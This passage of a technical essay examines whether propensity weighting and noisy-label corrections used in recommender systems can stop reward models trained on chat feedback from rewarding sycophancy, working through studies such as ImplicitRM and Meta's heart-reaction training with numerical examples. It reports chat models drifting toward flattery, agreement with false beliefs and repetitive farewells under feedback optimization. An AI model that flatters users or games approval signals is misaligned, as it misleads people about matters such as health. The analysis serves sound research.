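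They tested the method's limits by simulating clicks on documents that human judges had already rated for relevance. More data steadily improved the weighted ranking but hardly improved the unweighted one, because extra clicks repeat the same bias. But on small datasets the unweighted ranking was better, because the weights added too much random variation. Setting small propensities too high did little harm, but setting them too low could do a lot.

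Propensity methods can also tolerate mistaken clicks. Joachims and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the best ranking still scores highest if users click the relevant results they examine at one fixed rate and the irrelevant ones at a lower fixed rate. Clickbait breaks that condition, and so does users' tendency to trust whatever the engine ranks first.

Without swaps, if an engine always puts its best documents on top, researchers can't tell from the log whether people clicked them for their quality or their position. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) raises this problem for a popular type of neural ranking model. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that most tests of correction methods avoid it by assuming that position and relevance are independent.

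*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest public test, which used logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Baidu had released 1.2 billion search sessions and nearly 400,000 expert judgments of relevance. Several estimation methods found substantial position bias. Correcting for it reliably improved predictions of clicks but didn't consistently improve rankings by the experts' judgments. The click model may be too simple. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) argues that the chance of a click also depends on the quality of the whole list. Or users and experts may disagree about what a good result is, in which case better propensities would not fix the mismatch.

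### What the weights depend on

Propensity weighting requires that everyone have some chance of leaving a rating. If people who disliked a film never rated it, the log would contain only five-star ratings, and reweighting them could not recover the opinions of people who left no rating.

Propensity methods also require propensities that are known or can be estimated. When a recommender randomizes what it shows, the analyst can use the probabilities it assigned, but when users choose what to rate, the analyst has to model their choices. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) calls setting propensities a major challenge. For data such as clicks and purchases, developers commonly estimate propensities from an item's popularity, but popularity depends on both how many people came across the item and how many liked it.

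The hardest condition to defend is that no unmeasured factor influences both the rating and whether the person leaves one. Suppose the film site doesn't know who is a fan. It knows people's ages, but half of every age group are fans, so half of every age group leave a rating. The site correctly estimates a propensity of 50 percent for everyone of a given age, gives every rating a weight of 2, and gets 4.2 again. The doubly robust estimator doesn't help, because a model trained on the recorded ratings predicts 4.2 for everybody and its weighted errors cancel out.

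This is an instance of a general result that Li (2026) restates in *PUID*. When a hidden factor affects both what people click and what they think of it, both IPS and the doubly robust estimator can be biased even if the propensities are exactly right given everything the site has measured. Li gives a user's salary as one example. Xiao, Chen and Wang (2023) point out in *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* that nobody can check whether such factors exist in a real recommender.

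One response is to collect some ratings of randomly assigned items, which costs money and annoys users. Another is to assume a limit on how strong the hidden factor is and calculate how much the estimate could change. If we assume only that everyone's chance of rating on the film site lies between 20 and 80 percent, the 40 fives and 10 ones are compatible with a true mean anywhere from 3 to 4.5. Li's method estimates a separate limit for each pair of user and item. It assumes that the hidden factor matters less where the known features already predict who rates what.

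### The rating the user would have given

All these methods aim to estimate the rating a user would have given an item if they had rated it, a quantity that Li, Zheng and Wu define precisely. In the terms used for chat, this is approval, A, for everyone.

This is a sensible goal for films. People mostly watch films to enjoy them, they have usually seen a film before they rate it, and they know best whether they enjoyed it, so approval and task success are nearly the same. Joachims and colleagues make a similar case for search, where users know what they meant by a query and an expert has to guess.

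Even film ratings may not accurately report what users like. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that people rate items differently after reading other people's opinions, and *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) argues that IPS and doubly robust methods ignore the gap between recorded ratings and users' true preferences. Repeat ratings on LaunchCast were consistent, which is some reassurance, although people can be consistent in a judgment they borrowed from others. Both objections are about the accuracy of ratings and still treat the user's liking as the thing to measure. That is easier to accept for a comedy than for a documentary about a miracle cure, whose viewers may sincerely give it five stars and come away believing something false.

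## Does propensity weighting of chat feedback remove the reward for flattery?

Chat companies have a more extreme version of the film site's problem, because very few users rate answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users leave a thumbs up or down, and research suggesting that users become less satisfied if a system keeps asking for ratings. Rating an answer interrupts what the person was doing and usually brings them nothing in return.

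Companies want this feedback anyway, since paid annotators are expensive and may have different preferences from users. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained reward models on what people do in ordinary conversations, and some of them used propensity methods to account for missing feedback.

### Training on everyday feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict Love reactions, hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers labelled all messages without a heart 0, whether the user hated the message or just moved on. They then trained a chat model on a mixture of this reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety, and compared versions in a randomized test with at least a million prompts per version.

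The version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7 percent more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said "bye" more often, because users often give a heart to close a conversation. In the most heavily optimized version, some conversations turned into repeated farewells. Han and colleagues did not test for agreement with false beliefs, but they found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores.

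In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages. An automated classifier applied to 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, found no explicit feedback in 82 percent of these messages, negative feedback in 17 percent and positive feedback in 1 percent. The researchers eventually extracted 186,000 labelled answers, partly by counting relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. A reward model trained on these answers did better than much larger models on a test of whether a model prefers accurate answers to merely well-presented ones. Users often complain when they spot an error, and these complaints evidently carry some information about task success.

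These complaints are also misleading when a user resents a correct answer. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find users who had objected to justified refusals, and corrected about 572 labels. On test prompts where refusing was right, their smaller reward model scored the refusal higher 90.4 percent of the time with this step and 28.5 percent without it. Their pipeline had no similar check for users who reject a correct answer because it contradicts them.

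Chang and colleagues tried to infer the preferences of users who give no feedback. They recorded the mouse movements and, by webcam, the gaze of 59 crowd-workers reading chatbot answers. These signals raised the accuracy of predicting which of two answers a worker preferred from 55 to 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers chose the features using all their data, including the test data, so the real gain may be smaller. Such signals could fill in many missing ratings. However, the workers were reading about topics they had heard of but did not know well, so they would often have preferred a wrong answer without noticing the error.

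*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes that a deployed model should keep learning from its own conversations. Any pattern in who gives feedback would then affect the next version of the model and that version's conversations.

### From copies to likes

Copying an answer differs from a thumbs rating as evidence because it has no negative counterpart. A missing copy is ambiguous, like a missing click in a search log, because people paste good factual answers into documents but rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoyed it.

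Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method for such data called ImplicitRM. It starts from the equation

copied = liked × acted

where each term is 1 or 0. "Acted" means that the user was disposed to copy the answer if it pleased them. This divides all answers into four groups. If the user liked the answer and was disposed to act, there is a copy in the log. The other three groups (liked but passive, disliked but active, disliked and passive) all look the same, because none of them produces a copy.

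ImplicitRM trains two small networks that read the same numerical summary of the prompt and answer. One estimates h, the probability that the user liked the answer, and becomes the reward model. The other estimates t, the probability that the user was disposed to act, which is the propensity. For an answer that nobody copied, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user liked it anyway:

w = h(1 − t) / (1 − ht)

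The numerator is the probability that a user liked the answer but was passive, and the denominator is the probability that the user did not copy it. If 60 percent of users like an answer and 20 percent are disposed to act, then w is 0.48/0.88, or about 55 percent. The corresponding probability that the user was disposed to act is v = t(1 − h) / (1 − ht) for an uncopied answer. For a copied answer, w and v are both 1.

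With N answers, the two losses are

liking loss = −(1/N) Σ [ w log h + (1 − w) log(1 − h) ]

acting loss = −(1/N) Σ [ v log t + (1 − v) log(1 − t) ]

These are the standard losses for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the estimated probabilities w and v in place of the unobserved outcomes. Training alternates between computing w and v from the current networks and adjusting the networks to reduce the losses while holding w and v fixed.

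Wang and colleagues prove that the liking loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss computed from users' true likes. In the example, the 12 percent of answers with a copy count fully as likes and the other 88 percent count as 55 percent liked, which adds up to the correct 60 percent. However, the theorem requires the estimated probabilities of the four groups to equal the true ones. To meet that condition, one would have to know how many of the silent users were pleased, which is most of what the method is supposed to find out.

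### One copy rate, several explanations

Suppose users copy 12 percent of the answers to some type of question. It could be that 60 percent of users like the answers and 20 percent are inclined to act, or that 30 percent like them and 40 percent are inclined to act. For every 100 answers, the groups would be as follows.

| | 60% like, 20% act | 30% like, 40% act |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and active (copied) | 12 | 12 |
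| Liked but passive | 48 | 18 |
| Disliked but active | 8 | 28 |
| Disliked and passive | 32 | 42 |
| **Copies in the log** | **12** | **12** |

The log is the same in both cases, so a larger log would not help. The training procedure would not help either, because it returns whichever explanation the networks start from. Starting from the first gives 12 copied likes and 48 uncopied ones, or 60 percent again, and starting from the second gives 12 and 18, or 30 percent again. The equations also don't determine which factor is which, because exchanging h and t leaves the probability of a copy unchanged. In practice, the result depends on where the networks start and on how they generalize from one text to another.

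Search engines have a version of this problem. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) gives an example with four documents in two different orders, in which the analyst knows every click probability exactly. The probabilities determine how relevant two of the documents are, but for the other two they show only that one is twice as relevant as the other. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) finds that clicks can fail to determine relevance even in large real datasets, and that an engine can fix this by moving documents to other positions.

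That remedy has no equivalent when the feedback is whether a user copies an answer. In ImplicitRM, the chance that a user acts on an answer and the chance that they like it both depend on the prompt and the answer. Nobody can move small talk to a setting where people copy things without changing the prompt or the answer.

Outside information would help. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, use it in *CleanRM*, a later method for noisy feedback. They accept that one generally can't tell from feedback alone how often it is wrong, so they add a small set of trusted labels.

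### What ImplicitRM's experiments test

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which every answer has a score. They used helpfulness in HelpSteer, an overall score from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, and the severity of possible harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each score at its median into positive and negative, and treated this label as the user's true preference. They then simulated users copying answers, hid the scores, and checked how well each method predicted them on untouched test data.

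The comparison included a naive method, which treats every uncopied answer as disliked, along with IPS and about a dozen others. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
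| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPS | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

IPS did badly because it needs explicit ratings. To apply it to copies, the researchers had to count uncopied answers as dislikes, and weighting doesn't correct the labels that were wrong. The best competing methods were designed for data with positives but no confirmed negatives, and ImplicitRM leads them by much less than it leads the naive method. Its lead over the naive method on UltraFeedback also shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of liked answers that users copied rose from 10 to 90 percent.

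The simulation was an easier test than a real log. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a simulated user always acted on a positive answer and acted on a negative one half the time, and another setting controlled what share of the positives were hidden at random. The rate for negative answers had no effect on the data, because a disliked answer never produces a copy. Because the hiding was random, every liked answer had the same chance of a copy, regardless of its topic. The simulated users therefore lacked the habit that motivated the method, which is copying facts but not small talk.

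The researchers ran an ablation, switching off parts of the method. When they froze the acting network, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.646, which they took as evidence that the disposition to act varies between answers. The drop may only show that using a wrong acting rate hurts performance.

For sycophancy, the choice of labels matters more. The "true preference" in these experiments is a judgment of helpfulness, quality or safety, which is closer to task success than to approval. The simulated users copied only answers rated good by that judgment. Real users also copy answers that are pleasing but wrong, and ImplicitRM would count each of those copies as a definite success.

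Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They list among the limitations their assumption that a copy indicates a positive preference, and suggest that future work could allow for exceptions such as misclicks. But the user who copies the antibiotics schedule into a calendar does so on purpose, and the copy accurately records what that user liked.

The researchers also used their reward models to train two chat models and measured how safely they responded to harmful requests. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the safety score on HarmBench rose from 0.838 with the naive reward to 0.926 with ImplicitRM. The reward model had learned from safety labels, so this is a fair test of whether it recovered them. Testing whether an assistant trained on real copies flatters its users would require data on those copies.

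### A thousand chats

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) applies propensity weighting to clicks, copies and upvotes, on the premise that people give feedback mostly on answers they feel strongly about. It also uses a separate correction for feedback that is wrong. With both corrections combined, the paper reports gains of 49.2 percent on WildGuardMix and 32.7 percent on HarmBench, which are both safety benchmarks. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also from 2026, uses the name CausalRM for a different method, which tries to stop a reward model from learning shortcuts.

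In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chats, each user holds a false belief. Half the users get an answer that agrees with them, and 80 percent of these users approve of it. The other half get a correction, and 60 percent approve. Because people often use the rating buttons to complain, 30 percent of users who disapprove leave a rating, compared with 10 percent of those who approve.

| | Agreeing answers | Correcting answers |
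|---|---|---|
| Chats | 500 | 500 |
| Users who approve | 400 | 300 |
| Recorded thumbs up | 40 | 30 |
| Recorded thumbs down | 30 | 60 |
| Approval among recorded ratings | 57% | 33% |
| After weighting by answer type | 57% | 33% |
| After weighting by true propensities | 80% | 60% |
| Task success | 0% | 100% |

An analyst who looks only at the answers will find that 14 percent of the agreeing ones and 18 percent of the correcting ones have a rating. Weighting by the inverse of these propensities multiplies each of the 70 ratings of agreeing answers by about 7.1 and each of the 90 ratings of corrections by about 5.6. Each group now stands for its full 500 chats, but the share of thumbs up within each group doesn't change. As with unmeasured taste on the film site, a propensity that depends only on the prompt and the answer can't correct for unhappy users rating more often.

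Weighting by the inverse of the true propensities, 10 for each thumbs up and 3.33 for each thumbs down, restores the approval rates of 80 percent for the wrong answer and 60 percent for the other. The wrong answer still leads by 20 points because users actually liked it more.

Propensity weighting may not affect the trained assistant at all. A reward model that predicts thumbs up or down usually outputs log-odds. In the recorded ratings, the log-odds of approval are ln(40/30), or 0.29, for agreement and ln(30/60), or −0.69, for correction, a gap of 0.98. Among all users, they are ln(400/100), or 1.39, and ln(300/200), or 0.41, which is the same gap. Users who disapprove are three times as likely to leave a rating, so for both types of answer, the odds of approval in the recorded ratings are a third of the odds among all users. On the log scale, this lowers both scores by the same amount.

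Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the result of training. In the formula that Shapira and colleagues use for the trained model, that amount cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. If the model initially agrees half the time, training at strength 1 raises this to 73 percent with either set of scores. A reward model that produced probabilities instead of log-odds would show a small improvement, because the gap would shrink from 24 points to 20.

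### Where the true propensities would come from

The log doesn't show which of the users who left no rating approved of the answer. The 500 agreeing answers received 40 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. Those counts would result if 80 percent of users approved, and 10 percent of those who approved and 30 percent of those who disapproved left a rating. The same counts would result if 50 percent approved and the rating rates were 16 and 12 percent.

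One way out is to assume that approval alone determines whether people leave a rating, so that the rates are the same for both types of answer. Let a be the rate for users who approve and d the rate for users who disapprove. The approving and disapproving users must add up to 500 in each group, so

40/a + 30/d = 500

30/a + 60/d = 500

The only solution is a = 10 percent and d = 30 percent, and the analyst has recovered the true propensities from the log. But this estimate relies on the assumption that the rates are the same for both types of answer. If they are, recording shifts both log-odds equally, so the gap between them was already correct and the weights aren't needed to compare the two answers.

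In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) estimated what share of a chatbot's answers users would find satisfactory, and found that accuracy depended heavily on outside knowledge of response rates. They sorted conversations into topics, simulated thumbs ratings in which dissatisfied users responded more often, and used GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings missed the true share by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how strong the selection was. Bayesian models with only weak assumptions about response rates still missed by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rates fitted the ratings equally well. With a moderately informative assumption about those rates, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

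Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can get the necessary facts from any feedback channel, namely how often users give a thumbs up and by what ratio thumbs down outnumber thumbs up. That seems optimistic, because that ratio depends on both how many users are unhappy and how readily unhappy users click, and the original difficulty was separating the two.

The problem they address is still real. They cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested 34 percent quality when the corrected estimate was 83 percent. A company that believed the first number might spend months fixing a system that mostly worked. Propensity methods are also useful for comparing topics, where raw counts of copied responses can make good conversation look worthless next to good code. In both uses, the company wants to measure something close to user approval, and the weights help it account for users who gave no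 feedback.

### When silence itself rewards flattery

Missing ratings do distort the comparison between agreement and correction when people's reasons for staying silent differ between the two. For each type of answer,

recorded odds of approval = true odds × (rating rate of users who approve / rating rate of users who disapprove)

The gap in log-odds changes only if the ratio in brackets is different for agreeing and correcting answers.

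Suppose users who are grateful for a correction tend to leave the chat because they have what they came for, so they rate the correction 5 percent of the time instead of 10. The log then contains 15 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down for corrections, an approval rate of 20 percent, and the gap in favor of agreement grows from 0.98 to 1.67. Selection increases the incentive for sycophancy in this case, and weighting by the true propensities would bring the gap back to 0.98.

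The effect can be larger with hearts and copies if developers count silence as dislike. Suppose users approve of 60 percent of agreeing answers and 60 percent of corrections. Of the users who approve of an agreeing answer, 10 percent give it a heart. Only 5 percent of those who approve of a correction do, because half of the corrected users close the window first. Agreeing answers then get hearts 6 percent of the time and corrections 3 percent. A reward model trained on this log would score agreement about 0.72 higher in log-odds, even though users don't prefer it. This reward for flattery comes from counting silence as dislike, and a method with the right propensities would remove it completely.

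But people also leave because they are annoyed, like the second user in the antibiotics example. Suppose that, in the thousand chats, users who dislike a correction rate it only 5 percent of the time instead of 30, with everything else unchanged. Corrections now have 30 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, which is 75 percent approval against 57 percent for agreement. A reward model trained on the raw ratings would score corrections higher, but only because most of the users who disliked them left without rating. Weighting by the true propensities would make up for those missing ratings, and agreement would win again, by 80 percent to 60.

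## Can approval be corrected as a noisy measurement of success?

Even with perfect propensities, approval in the thousand chats is still 80 percent for answers that endorse a false belief and 60 percent for corrections. An analyst could treat approval as an imperfect test of task success, since users sometimes approve of answers that failed and withhold approval from answers that worked. Doctors can estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test if they know its error rates, and recommender researchers have tried the same approach with ratings.

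### One pair of error rates for everything

*Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* describes mistaken ratings with two numbers. The false-positive rate, FP, is the chance that a user who doesn't truly like an item rates it positively. The false-negative rate, FN, is the chance that a user who does like it rates it negatively. The researchers have in mind people who follow public opinion or fill in a form carelessly, and they assume that both rates are the same for every user and item. If a share s of users truly like an item, the share a who rate it positively is

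a = (1 − FN) · s + FP · (1 − s)

Suppose FP is 10 percent and FN is 20 percent, and 60 of a film's 100 viewers like it. Then 48 of those 60 rate it positively, as do 4 of the other 40, which makes 52. An analyst who knows both error rates can work backwards:

s = (a − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

Here that gives 0.42 / 0.7, or 60 percent.

Training works with individual ratings, so the researchers build the correction into the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction. Write ℓ(1) for the penalty if the user truly likes the item and ℓ(0) for the penalty if the user doesn't. Their surrogate loss is

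after a positive rating: [(1 − FP) · ℓ(1) − FN · ℓ(0)] / (1 − FN − FP)

after a negative rating: [(1 − FN) · ℓ(0) − FP · ℓ(1)] / (1 − FN − FP)

With the film's error rates, each positive rating counts as 1.29 likes and −0.29 dislikes, and each negative rating counts as 1.14 dislikes and −0.14 likes. The 52 positive and 48 negative ratings then add up to 60 likes and 40 dislikes.

The cancellation works at any error rates that don't add up to 1. A user who truly likes the item leaves a positive rating with probability 1 − FN and a negative one with probability FN. In the average of the two surrogate losses, the ℓ(0) terms cancel, and ℓ(1) is left with the factor

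[(1 − FN)(1 − FP) − FN · FP] / (1 − FN − FP) = 1

The same happens for users who don't like the item, with the roles exchanged. To handle missing ratings as well, the researchers replaced the ordinary loss with the surrogate loss in IPS and the doubly robust estimator.

They also propose a way to find the error rates without an outside check, which requires two assumptions. One is that FP and FN add up to less than 1, so that a always rises with s. The other, called weak separability, is that the data include at least one case where the user is certain to like the item and one where the user is certain not to. When the user is certain not to like the item, s is 0, so every positive rating is a mistake and a equals FP. When the user is certain to like it, s is 1 and a equals 1 − FN. The analyst therefore predicts the rate of positive ratings for every case, takes the lowest as FP, and subtracts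 the highest from 1 to get FN.

The researchers tested this on film ratings after adding mistakes at the rates in the example. They estimated the average error of several artificial predictors, including one that rated some of the least popular films as the most popular. For that predictor, the ordinary doubly robust estimate differed from the true average error by 19 percent. Correcting for mistaken ratings reduced the gap to 9 percent with estimated error rates and to 1.3 percent with the true ones. Part of the difference between these two results probably arises because the simulation violated weak separability. Every film had between a 10 and 90 percent chance of a true like, so even perfect predictions would have produced estimated error rates of 17 and 27 percent instead of the true 10 and 20. The researchers list weak separability and the need for accurate error rates as limitations.

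CausalRM, Wang and colleagues' method for clicks, copies and upvotes, applies the idea from recommender systems to chat. It models how mistaken feedback arises and uses a surrogate loss that equals, on average, the loss on error-free feedback. ImplicitRM, also from Wang and colleagues, makes the more extreme assumption that users copy an answer only if they liked it, which sets the false-positive rate to zero.

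### The correction applied to the thousand chats

The recommender version is meant to recover what users truly like, but the algebra works for any yes-or-no fact. To remove the reward for flattery, an analyst could therefore let s stand for task success and a for approval.

In the thousand chats, the lowest approval rate is 60 percent, for corrections, and the highest is 80 percent, for agreeing answers. The method therefore estimates FP as 0.60 and FN as 0.20. The estimated success rate is then (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.20, or 100 percent, for agreeing answers and (0.60 − 0.60) / 0.20, or zero, for corrections, which is the exact reverse of the true rates.

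Weak separability holds in this example, since all the corrections worked and all the agreeing answers failed. The other assumption is false. Users approved of 80 percent of the answers that failed, so the true FP is 0.80. They disapproved of 40 percent of the answers that worked, so the true FN is 0.40, and the two rates add up to 1.2. With those rates, the formula divides by −0.2 and gives the right success rates, 0 percent for the agreeing answers and 100 percent for the corrections.

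Requiring FP + FN < 1 is the same as requiring users to approve of working answers more often than failing ones. This is reasonable for most questions people ask an assistant, but it fails in conversations where flattery gets more approval than a working answer. Approval data can't identify these conversations, because the same data could appear whether approval rises or falls with success.

A real log would also contain ordinary questions, and the extreme approval rates would probably come from those. Suppose users approve of garbled answers 10 percent of the time and of excellent recipes 95 percent of the time. The method then infers an FP of 0.10 and an FN of 0.05, and estimates success rates of 82 percent for the agreeing answers and 59 percent for the corrections. The wrong answer's lead grows from 20 points to almost 24, and from 0.98 to 1.18 in log-odds, which set the reward gap. When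 the same pair of error rates applies to every answer and adds up to less than 1, the method only rescales approval, so it can never rank a correction above a more popular wrong answer.

### Why more approval data would not help

The error rates need to differ between agreeing and correcting answers, since the error is differential. But then each type of answer has its own equation,

a = (1 − FN) · s + FP · (1 − s)

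with one observed number, a, and three unknowns. Several sets of values fit the thousand chats perfectly.

| | Agreeing answers | Correcting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Observed approval | 80% | 60% |
| Honest ratings: success | 80% | 60% |
| Honest ratings: FP and FN | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Flattered users: success | 0% | 100% |
| Flattered users: FP and FN | 80% and 10% | 30% and 40% |

If ratings are honest, 80 percent of agreeing answers worked and the company should reward them, but if users are flattered, none of those answers worked. Both explanations give the same probability to every possible log, so collecting more chats would not help distinguish them. Even in the flattered case, the false positive and false negative rates (FP and FN) add up to less than 1 for each type of answer. Assuming that users prefer answers that work within each type therefore does not rule that case out.

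Any success rate fits the data. Suppose users approve of the same share, a, of the answers that work and the answers that fail. The right-hand side of the equation then becomes a · s + a · (1 − s), which equals a for every s between 0 and 1. Splitting the chats by topic, length or anything else in the log doesn't help, because each group has its own approval rate and its own three unknowns. To narrow the possibilities, the analyst needs an assumption or a measurement from outside the approval data.

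Some methods for noisy feedback assume that mistaken ratings are exceptions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most corrections assume uniform error rates, while real mistakes depend on the prompt and answer. Its method, SelectiveRM, compares each rating with the model's predictions for similar texts and leaves out a fixed share of the ratings, starting with those that fit worst. That could remove careless clicks. But if it left out a tenth of the ratings in the thousand chats, they would probably be the 100 thumbs down for agreeing answers, since those go against the largest majority. Those ratings are accurate because the answers failed, and without them the wrong answer would have 100 percent approval.

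Pan and colleagues also used an automated tool to look for mislabelled examples. It flagged 1.4 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 39 percent of HH-RLHF and 48 percent of SHP, which records votes on Reddit. Such tools flag labels that clash with the pattern in the rest of the data, so they are likely to miss mistakes that most raters share.

Pairwise choices have the same weakness. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* shows that a method can in effect treat asymmetric errors in choices as symmetric. If errors are symmetric, the majority still picks the better answer as long as people err less than half the time. But a persuasive endorsement of a false belief may win most of its comparisons, which would violate that condition.

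### What recommender researchers added to the clicks

Recommender researchers have faced several versions of the problem that a click does not always indicate a good result, and each of their solutions uses other information alongside clicks. Whether each would work for chat depends on whether a company could find the same kind of information there.

People trust a search engine, so they click some top results that don't suit them. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, analyze this trust bias with a model that Agarwal and colleagues had proposed in 2019. A user examines position k with probability θ_k, then clicks with probability c_k if the result is relevant and w_k if it isn't. If v is the document's probability of being relevant, then

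P(click at position k) = α_k · v + β_k

where α_k = θ_k · (c_k − w_k) and β_k = θ_k · w_k. The added term β_k stands for clicks that come from trust alone.

Suppose users always examine the top result and click it 90 percent of the time if it is relevant and 40 percent if it isn't. They examine the fifth result half the time, and when they do, they click it 90 percent of the time if it is relevant and 10 percent if it isn't. A document relevant to 20 percent of users gets clicks from 50 percent of them in first place. A document relevant to 40 percent gets clicks from 21 percent in fifth place. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) divides these click rates by the examination rates, which gives 50 and 42 percent and ranks the worse document higher. An affine correction subtracts β_k, the click rate for irrelevant results at position k, then divides by α_k, the amount by which the click rate for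 relevant results exceeds β_k. This gives (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20 percent and (0.21 − 0.05) / 0.40 = 40 percent, which match the true relevance rates.

Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no choice of propensities lets IPS reliably correct for trust bias. IPS weights clicks to make up for missing ones, but it can't subtract the mistaken clicks that trust adds. In their experiments with partly simulated clicks, the affine correction came closer to the best possible ranking than earlier methods did.

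The correction is possible because a search engine can show the same document in different positions without changing its relevance. Comparing the click rates then ranks the documents by relevance, provided that relevance raises clicks at every position, which Vardasbi and colleagues assume. A chat company could likewise show the same answer with and without a compliment, since the compliment doesn't change whether the answer works. It can't vary agreement this way, because endorsing antibiotics for a cold and correcting the user are different answers with different consequences.

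Clickbait comes closer to sycophancy, because the item itself attracts the undeserved click. In *Clicks can be Cheating*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) separate what a user sees before clicking, such as a title or cover image, from the content seen afterwards. They train a model to predict clicks from both, then estimate how many clicks the title and cover would get on their own and reduce the item's score accordingly. If a video has a 30 percent chance of a click and its title and cover alone would have a 25 percent chance, little of the appeal comes from the content.

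This correction requires knowing which features attract approval without contributing to success. For chat, it would need a list of features such as praise, warmth and agreement, and a model that predicts how much approval they would earn by themselves. Subtracting the effect of praise seems safe, but subtracting the effect of agreement would also lower the scores of answers that agree with users whose beliefs are true. In the thousand chats, agreement is the only recorded difference between the two types of answer, so subtracting its effect would remove the whole 20-point gap and at best produce a tie.

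*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses one signal with a known meaning, called an anchor, as the added information. Twitter users could click "See less often" on a tweet, and the paper assumes that anyone who did so did not value it. Suppose users press the button on 8 percent of the tweets they don't value, whatever else they did with the tweet, and never on the ones they value. If they press it on 1 percent of the tweets they retweet, they did not value about one in eight of those tweets. If they press it on 4 percent of the tweets they click on, they did not value half of them.

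Milli and colleagues require an anchor to meet three conditions. It must depend on value whatever else the user does, it can't influence the other behaviors, and once a user has clicked it, its meaning can't depend on the behaviors that led up to it. They prove that these conditions, together with a few other quantities, determine the probability that a user values a tweet given everything the user did. Not all of those quantities were measured. The researchers set the overall share of valued tweets to one half, and they estimated how behavior differs between valued and unvalued tweets by comparing random recommendations with algorithmic ones, a step they call heuristic. In the model fitted to data from millions of Twitter users, a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply is stronger evidence than a click.

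Thumbs down would be a poor anchor for task success. In the thousand chats, every correction that got a thumbs down had worked, and every agreeing answer that got one had failed. The meaning of a thumbs down therefore depends on whether the answer agreed with the user, which is the feature under study. A better anchor would indicate failure regardless of what the user believed, such as an error message when the user runs the assistant's code. For health advice, the nearest equivalents usually arrive only after the user has acted on the answer.

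Interaction-grounded learning tries to learn what all the feedback means while the system is running. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) note that this is impossible without assumptions about how feedback relates to the hidden reward. They assume that each user shows satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction the same way for every item, and that each piece of feedback comes from only one of these states. They also assume that users are indifferent to more than half of random recommendations.

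The system learns to predict which item it showed from the user's reaction. If the reaction only reflects indifference, it can at most double the probability of any item. The system therefore treats a reaction that more than doubles the probability as a sign that the user felt strongly. It can't distinguish delight from disgust, so Maghakian and colleagues add a signal that is definitely negative, such as a dislike. They tried the method with data from an image recommender that serves hundreds of millions of users. Without the negative signal, the method increased dislikes by about 34 percent and reduced likes by about 5 percent compared with the existing system. With the signal, dislikes rose by an estimated 7 percent, but the uncertainty ranged from a 25 percent fall to a 27 percent rise.

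This method can identify task success in chat only if users react to a working answer the same way whether it agrees with them or corrects them. Sycophancy arises because users react differently in the two cases. The method might recover satisfaction from mouse movements and follow-up questions, but it would need another source for a signal that an answer definitely failed.

### Checking a random sample

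The most direct addition is to measure success itself. In an audit, a company draws separate random samples of chats where the answer agreed with the user and chats where it corrected the user. Experts or a reliable checker then decide whether each answer worked, without seeing the user's rating. Suppose an audit of 200 chats of each type, drawn from a log that includes both true and false beliefs and in which every user left a rating, gives the following results.

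| | Agreeing answers | Correcting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Audited chats | 200 | 200 |
| Answers that worked | 150 | 160 |
| Worked, and the user approved | 135 | 96 |
| Failed, and the user approved | 40 | 8 |
| Approval | 87.5% | 52% |
| Task success | 75% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 80% (40 of 50) | 20% (8 of 40) |
| False-negative rate | 10% (15 of 150) | 40% (64 of 160) |

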